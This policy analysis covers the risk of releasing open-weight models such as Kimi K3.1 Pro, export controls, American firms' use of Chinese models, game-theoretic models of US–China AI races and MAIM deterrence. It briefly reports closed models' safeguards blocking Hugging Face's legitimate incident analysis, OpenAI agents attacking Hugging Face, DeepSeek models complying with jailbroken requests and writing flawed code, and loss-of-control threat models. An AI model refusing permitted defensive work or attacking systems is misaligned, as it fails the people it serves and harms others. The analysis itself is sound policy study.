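A developer's estimate of the risk of releasing a model's weights depends largely on which other model it uses for comparison. A closed model may be more capable, but its owner can refuse requests and ban accounts, so a developer that compares only raw scores will understate the risk of release. Comparing the model with the best existing open model avoids this mistake but can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Ten releases that each raise a hacking score by 5 points raise it by 50 in total, even though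 each looks harmless compared with the one before. A developer could guard against this by also comparing its model with the open models of a year earlier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an unusually good case for the test, because Moonshot measured the model's hacking ability with and without a precaution. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed this ability rising steadily as training continued. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

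It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The table adds scores from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, including results on ExploitBench, a public test built on flaws in Chrome's code. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score comes from the British and American government test.

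| Model | Weights | Moonshot's test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | – | 91.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | Never released | 90.5 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | 85.7 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 57.1 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 33.3 | 32 |

Filtering the data removed only a small part of the skill, cancelling about a sixth of the rise from Kimi K3's score. Allowing three attempts at each task hides some of the effect. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from 54 to 43 per cent. But under the same assumptions, the filtered model would solve more than 99 per cent of tasks given ten attempts at each, so an attacker who kept trying would lose little. Someone with suitable data could also train some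 of the missing skill back in.

Filtering probably had little effect because writing an attack relies on much of the same knowledge as finding and fixing ordinary bugs, which Moonshot wanted to keep. It should work better for dangerous knowledge that overlaps little with the rest of a model's training, such as how to handle particular pathogens.

Even so, the cuts changed the marginal-risk result. K3.1 Pro would otherwise have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the strongest open model in Moonshot's comparison, but it scored slightly lower, so on this test its release gave attackers little that they could not already download. This finding depends on DeepSeek's score on one test. If V4.1-Flash proved weaker elsewhere, the relevant comparison might be GLM-5.3, which K3.1 Pro beat by 20 points on ExploitBench.

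Moonshot applied a looser standard. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said that it aimed not to release weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a rule lets open weights trail the closed frontier by three months, however dangerous that frontier becomes. It also makes no distinction between guarded and unguarded models. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Mythos 5 on one important benchmark, and Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

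Judging by Moonshot's own numbers, publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro was defensible, but the company did it too soon. It opened hosted access on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. Since its test used flaws that were already public, attackers would gain most against organisations that had not yet patched them. Another month or two of hosted access alone would have given those organisations time to install the patches, though users who need to keep their data in-house would have had to wait longer for the model.

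### Where export controls can reach

American export law largely leaves published material alone. The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5, sanctions law similarly exempts existing "informational materials". The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 likewise did not control published weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the published model that used the most. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the range of closed models the rule controlled.

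The rule, which BIS never enforced, also covered weights that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips. In principle that included many Chinese models, but a Chinese laboratory could have avoided the rule by publishing its weights.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints, which are steps that few people can avoid and that a government can supervise. Two examples are the supply of chips and the period before publication, when one company holds the weights and officials know whom to contact. Downloading isn't a chokepoint, because a copy can come from any country and leaves no shipment to inspect.

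Using that second chokepoint means forbidding publication or limiting who may download. An article in Just Security argued against doing this through export controls. It argued that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home or models from abroad. The argument is persuasive against broad controls but weaker against a narrow control on a model far more dangerous than anything already public, since the aim there is to end open access.

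The Chinese government can regulate Chinese developers directly before they publish a model, while the American government can influence them only indirectly, through chips. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list and required exporters to register transfers of those technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists thresholds for large models that include training with 10^26 operations, two trillion or more parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The rules would not cover hosted access.

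Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 19 days after the proposal, although the model's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the size threshold. The ministries have not yet settled what counts as exporting a model, but developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private.

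### Hostile groups, dependence and independence

Hostile groups already use open models. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike, a security company, found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These cases show that open models are misused, but they don't show that the models added risk, because the attackers might have succeeded with other software.

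The pace of improvement is stronger evidence of danger. The committees cite a September finding by an American developer that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. Defenders waiting for access to Mythos had five months before anyone with enough chips could use a similar model.

Dependence on Chinese models is a different kind of risk. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Companies can also change their terms. Moonshot's licence requires any business that sells K3.1 Pro as a service and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But neither Beijing nor Moonshot can switch off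 copies that people already hold. If the supply stopped, users would lose only future versions, and their old copies would fall behind over the following months.

A hosted American model can become unavailable in an evening, as Fable 5 did in June. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned at the G7 summit that month that if the United States could cut off access from one day to the next, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Open weights from any country protect a smaller state against that kind of interruption. They also let the state adapt a model to its own language and laws, and run it without sending citizens' records abroad.

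Open weights increase competition too, because any company with servers can host the model, and rival hosts push the price towards the cost of computing. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a version that nobody will change or withdraw.

Defenders sometimes need a model without safeguards as much as attackers do. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how, during the July attack on Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the intrusion. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran on their own servers.

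The country that supplies the models may gain influence over what others build. Chinese open-weight models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. The Manhattan Institute also reports that 81 per cent of large Chinese releases carried permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. Downloads are a weak measure of influence, but a ministry that has trained staff and written software around one family of models will probably consider that family's next model first.

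### American companies that use Chinese models

The House committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models and published their report on 20 November 2026. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash, which delivers food and other goods, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

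*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text, though the committees did not calculate the cost to a company of running an open model on its own machines.

The committees found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy but are hard to track. In August, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across the whole economy could be higher or lower, because this figure leaves out both companies that run models privately, as the committees stress, and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Airbnb says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American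 models.

In their foreword, the committees' chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that models are harder to trace because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into other products. That is true of hidden copies, but once a company knows which model it is running, replacing it usually means testing and adjusting software, without having to replace physical equipment. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models.

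Uren finds the report vague about security, because any AI system may have faults that ordinary tests miss. Outside tests give more specific grounds for concern. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the CAISI study, so the jailbreak result does not show that openness makes models vulnerable. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model.

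These faults matter most where a model handles sensitive data or can act without approval. DoorDash treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the files, which is a sensible approach for a model of any origin.

The committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren favours the programme because companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good alternative. The White House has been slow to take up the subject. Stan (2026) observed in *The US critical tech list has crypto,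 not open-weight AI* that the White House's August strategy for national security technology named 15 critical areas without mentioning open weights.

According to the Hindustan Times, three people told Reuters that Trump administration officials had discussed a milder measure, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would discourage the practice without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would cost little and help fill the gap in the usage figures. But customers could not learn from a notice of a model's origin whether the company has tested it or where their data goes. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. Officials would also have to decide whether the requirement covers products such as Cursor's, which uses a Chinese model that the company trained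 much further. For security, a private inventory for regulators that includes test results would be more useful than a public list of names.

### Restricting American releases or scheduling them

The United States could limit what its companies publish, but this would often fail because users can switch to foreign models. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model and will build on open ones. If American companies stopped publishing, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would not slow.

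The marginal-risk test shows when this objection holds. In early December Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed K3.1 Pro by nearly three months. A ban on models like Ergo would take little from hostile groups, who could download something better from China. A ban on publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra would deny them more, because no open model comes close to its hacking skill. A domestic limit can therefore work if it applies only to models clearly more dangerous than the best foreign open model, and if officials revise it as that model improves. Applying the limit would require testing models before release, which is a reason to agree with Tech Policy Press that federal risk reviews should include open-weight models.

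The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress grant the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want when they cooperate against security threats, including Chinese distillation. In return, a laboratory would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then plan around American open-weight models, which are now released voluntarily and only occasionally.

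The institute accepts that the releases would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratories' own business. These aims conflict. To match K3.1 Pro, a laboratory would need to publish a model about three months behind the frontier, and a model that recent may have hacking skills that no evaluator should approve. Moonshot's experience suggests that filtering would remove only some of those skills. Publishing weights would also help rivals distill the model, because they could generate as many answers as they liked without using an account that could be banned.

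A workable version would let a failed evaluation cancel a scheduled release, since a fixed date would otherwise pressure evaluators to approve it. It could also favour smaller models for office work, translation and customer service, which account for much of American companies' use of Chinese models. These models would not need to lead in programming, the skill most closely tied to hacking. Cursor and other coding companies would gain less and might stay with Chinese models or pay more for closed American ones.

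## How to judge whether rival states will race or hold back

An American ban on open weights achieves little if Chinese developers publish something equivalent. Many people similarly doubt that one country can achieve much by slowing AI development, because they expect another to build the most powerful systems anyway. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the underlying assumption that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Whether that is true depends on what the winner would gain and how likely a shared catastrophe is.

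### Three games for the same two states

Suppose states A and B are both developing superintelligence, and each can race or hold back. Holding back means developing it slowly and carefully, which in this example makes it safe. If both choose the same course, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time. The winner gains a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. But a winner that raced may lose control of its system, in which case nobody gets the prize and each state loses 400.

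If the chance of losing control is 15 per cent and only A races, A can expect

0.8 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400) = 20

If both race, A wins half the time but suffers the catastrophe whichever state causes it:

0.5 × 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = −17.5

The table gives A's expected payoffs. B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Prize | Chance that a racing winner loses control | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | Game |
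|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50 | 60 | 4 | 27.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 15% | 50 | 20 | −28 | −17.5 | Stag hunt |
| 100 | 30% | 50 | −40 | −76 | −85 | Restraint is best for each |
| 400 | 15% | 200 | 224 | 32 | 110 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At 5 per cent, A gets 60 instead of 50 by racing if B holds back, and 27.5 instead of 4 if B races. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 27.5 each, although each would get 50 if both held back.

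At 15 per cent, each state does best by copying the other. Both prefer mutual restraint, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and chase a hare. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence puts states in this position, which it calls a trust dilemma. At 30 per cent, holding back is better for A even if B races, because A might still win and would then avoid the catastrophe.

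In the last row, a prize four times as large turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two analysts can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether states will race, if one expects the winner to dominate the world and the other expects a brief advantage.

In a stag hunt, whether A should hold back depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. With a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 26 per cent likely to do so too. With a 10 per cent chance, A needs to be at least 63 per cent confident. Seeing what a rival is doing is therefore especially valuable when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

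Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general condition for the first two games. States face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × M > c

where x is the chance that the slower state finishes first when only one races, M is how much more the first state gains than the second, and c is the shared cost of racing. If x is 0.2 and M is 100, the left side is 30. A shared cost below 30 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher one produces a stag hunt. Their model never makes restraint the best reply to a racing rival, because a single racing state exposes both to the full cost.

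They also consider states that choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Suppose racing gives a state a payoff 10 points higher than restraint in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, restraint is worthwhile only if its payoff in the other rounds is at least about 1.1 points higher than that of racing. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to be at least 10 points higher. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as states come to believe that AGI is close. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation if they accumulate.

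### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion: once a race is under way, even the prospect of ruin will not stop it. Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state considering a nuclear first strike needs a prize of at least

V* = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

where p is the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of attacking. The formula assumes that a state that waits keeps what it has, and it makes a first strike less attractive as the damage from retaliation rises.

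For AI, p is the chance that the first state to deploy AGI keeps it under control, and D is the damage to each state if it does not. A state that deploys expects p × V − (1 − p) × D − I. A state that waits while its rival deploys gets none of the prize but faces the same danger, so it expects −(1 − p) × D. The danger is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Deploying first is then better whenever the prize exceeds I / p. With I = 1, the two formulas give these results:

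| Chance of success (p) | Damage (D) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 910 | 10 |

Suppose the prize is 2, p is 0.9 and D is 10. A state that deploys expects to lose 0.2, but one that waits for its rival to deploy expects to lose 1, so both states deploy. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting a loss, here from 1.1 to 2.2, the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the region extends to 12.2, so a greater danger makes more races irrational for the world without making any of them less attractive to the racers.

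The cancellation requires the rival to deploy for certain if the first state waits. If there is only a chance r that it will, and otherwise nobody deploys, the prize needed becomes

(I + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × D) / p

Setting r to 1 gives Tan's result, and setting it to 0 gives the nuclear formula. With p = 0.9 and D = 100, a state that is 90 per cent sure its rival will deploy needs a prize of 2.2 to justify deploying, twice what it needs if it is certain. At 50 per cent it needs 6.7. If D is 1,000, the same 10 per cent doubt raises the required prize to 12.2. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless the state is certain its rival will deploy.

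Tan partly accepts this point. If monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could weigh the dangers as if it had no rival. But a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush to deploy an unsafe system. The model also leaves out sabotage, which could stop a rival's project without a race.

The cancellation also fails if one state is more careful than the other. Suppose a state thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling AGI and its rival only 80 per cent. With D = 10 and I = 1, it should deploy for any prize above zero, since going first reduces the danger. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap", because each state may believe it is the safer one. A state that thought its rival was safer would need a larger prize to justify deploying than in the basic model. Sharing research on how to control AI could therefore reduce the pressure to race, by giving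 each side less reason to fear the other's carelessness.

Tan proposes two remedies, private liability and sharing the prize. Under private liability, a state would deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if no independent body had certified the system as safe. Only the deploying state would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out. Sharing the prize reduces the reward for being first. In the example with p = 0.9 and D = 10, guaranteeing the loser a third of the gains would stop either state from deploying before the benefits to both outweighed the dangers to both. Sharing would be hard to enforce, because a winner powerful enough to dominate the world could also break its promise. The loser would therefore need something the winner could not easily take back, such as control of part of the hardware.

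### Four worlds, and the case for a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Their model resembles the example of states A and B. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. They vary the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the severity of a catastrophe relative to the prize.

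This produces four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they are in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause because each prefers to. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little other hope of winning.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty. The state that is well ahead would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

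| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the prize | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Stag hunt | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Stag hunt | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the model, evenly matched states face a stag hunt once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of the prize. Each state then does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. At about 8.9 times, holding back becomes best for each state whatever the other does. These thresholds depend heavily on quantities that nobody can measure. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the second threshold to 2.2, partly because the formulas then make racing less helpful. Officials should therefore use the model to see which beliefs favour restraint, and distrust its precise predictions.

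The three models differ mainly in what happens to a state that holds back:

| | Tan | Abraham and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Deploys for certain | Races or holds back | Races or pauses |
| Danger to a state that holds back while its rival races | The same as if it had raced | The same as if it had raced | Lower, because the careful state may still win |
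| What the loser gets | Almost nothing | Less than the winner | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner |
| Result | A race, however great the danger | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt | Any of four worlds |

Tan's assumption that the rival will certainly deploy fits two states that are both days from deployment. It fits less well while Chinese models trail American ones by months and neither government has decided to deploy superintelligence, so the other two models are better guides for now. But Roussel and colleagues make restraint look too easy by assuming that a pause removes all the danger and still lets one of the pausing states win the prize. A real moratorium would postpone the prize, perhaps indefinitely, and might leave some danger.

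They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when governments held AI safety summits and set up testing institutes. Public concern has persisted, but American policy has changed. In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His view matters because, in these models, a danger restrains leaders only if they believe in it.

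### Whether the two countries are racing

Game theorists assume a contest and ask how states will behave in it, while international relations scholars also study how leaders come to see a contest. In the theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and colleagues in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, whether or not the threat is real. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that would normally meet resistance, such as working in secret, suspending rules or spending huge sums without much debate.

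American debate about AI offers clear examples of securitisation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Trump administration has cited competition as a reason to remove regulation. The Commerce Department's June order barring foreigners from Fable 5 shows how quickly a security rationale can override ordinary procedure. Those who warn that AI could cause human extinction are also making a securitising argument, because they use a threat to survival to justify a moratorium that would otherwise seem extreme.

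The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race with China "the most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if fear of China leads to lighter regulation.

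Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be strange in an all-out race. Beijing has also held back deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips and let Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which a government desperate to reach superintelligence first would hardly have done.

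Some of this evidence has weakened since October. The United States has restricted chip rentals, China has proposed export controls on large models, and Alibaba has kept its latest flagship model private. These changes show that both governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic technology, but not that either is sacrificing safety to reach superintelligence first.

Those who reply that competition is real also have good evidence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress if necessary. The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not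 to slow down alone, which many of the signatories see in their own jobs.

The dispute over whether the United States and China are racing is partly about what "race" means. Companies clearly compete for customers and for the best AI models, and both governments want their own companies to lead. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States almost regardless of the risk or expense, and only that kind of race has the single winner assumed in the bleakest models of competition. An analyst should look for direct signs of such a race, such as the state concentrating chips in a few laboratories, researchers no longer publishing, and developers skipping safety tests to release or use AI models sooner. Ambitious corporate plans are weaker evidence, because companies also use them to attract investors.

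Even inaccurate race rhetoric can make a rival's restraint seem less likely. In the stag hunt with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state should hold back if it is 40 per cent confident that its rival will, but race if speeches about winning reduce that confidence to 20 per cent. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Washington could reduce this risk without giving up much by describing what it wants to protect, such as its networks or its chip supply, without presenting AI as a contest that only one country can win.

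### The three dangers of racing

The "triple risk" in their title is losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first is easy to overlook because advocates of racing tend to assume their own side will win. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might misjudge the balance of power and end up at war. War could also start because one side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a danger that still looks theoretical, but they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

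An AI race carries the risk that people will lose control of the systems they build, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. Racing leaves less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. When there are several developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

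Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued the opposite, that racing can make AI safer. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, while one that is level with its rival has no time to spare. The logic is sound, and the four-worlds model supports it, since a state well ahead will pause to avoid a less severe catastrophe than an evenly matched state would. But the leader has to choose to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They also object that China might attack before the United States finished. A race also gives the country behind a reason to speed up, which shrinks the lead.

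### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is a small test of whether a leading developer will give up some of its lead. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved technical staff to security and alignment work and paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

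Anthropic had previously attached more conditions to slowing down. In June it suggested a coordinated slowdown or pause, but only if the other leading laboratories joined and there was a credible way to check that they had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) observed that he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting independent evaluators. The November delay did not depend on anyone else. OpenAI had also acted alone when it paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

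These pauses count against the strongest form of Tan's argument, that even a serious accident will not slow the race unless it changes what the winner and loser receive. But Tan's model concerns the final decision to deploy AGI, and a company gives up far less by delaying one training run. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The six-week delay was between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead over China but could be about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, so it was a larger concession to OpenAI than to China.

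The delay may also have served Anthropic's interests. It was partly meant to protect model weights from theft, and a company whose weights are stolen loses much of its lead. Amodei argues that responsible practices help with recruitment and that competitors then copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that holds back therefore gets some of the benefit itself, which makes restraint easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encourages others to do the same, so better practices may not make up for the added speed.

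Other critics doubt that the delay set Anthropic back much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy. The filing is good evidence that a delay took place, because a false statement to investors could bring legal penalties, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the delay set Anthropic back.

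For rivals, the difficulty of verifying a pause matters more than Anthropic's motives for it. In a stag hunt, a pause can build trust only if others can see it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic could move towards this by letting its embedded evaluators publish the planned and actual start dates of training, along with the safety conditions it set in advance. If training starts in January before Anthropic has met those conditions, the pause was only a scheduling change.

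Even a verified pause by one company would be little evidence of what governments will do. After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but Trump refused to slow down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei combined his call with support for restricting chip exports to China and for measures against distillation. Beijing could understandably see this as a plan to slow China more than the United States.

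Amodei's November essay also sets a limit on Anthropic's restraint. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic is therefore behaving like a leader with time to spare. If Chinese laboratories came within a few weeks of the frontier, Anthropic's stated position would give it a reason to speed up, and Tan's assumptions would fit the contest best at that point. Anyone who wants to rely on restraint should have ways to verify it, and formal limits if possible, before the gap becomes that small.

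## How to deter a rival's AI project, and whether it can work

A state that does not trust its rival to hold back can threaten to wreck the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a national strategy around such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

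### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to disable a rival's AI project when the rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. Either outcome would endanger the state's survival, so the state has reason to act before either can happen.

They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade's worth of progress would take a year.

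They also argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres stand above ground, where missiles can reach them. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building one above ground and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. A state that wants to stop a project can escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

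They conclude that MAIM is already the default condition between the AI powers, because the motive and the means exist. The measures that would keep it stable mostly do not. Governments would have to:

- tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate
- build large data centres far from cities
- agree not to fortify them
- keep AI chips away from reckless regimes and terrorists
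- let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service

The third measure is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. For the last measure, the three authors suggest AI inspectors that could examine a site and report only whether it complied, though they call this technology speculative. They want the standoff to allow time for verified agreements and do not expect it to last for decades.

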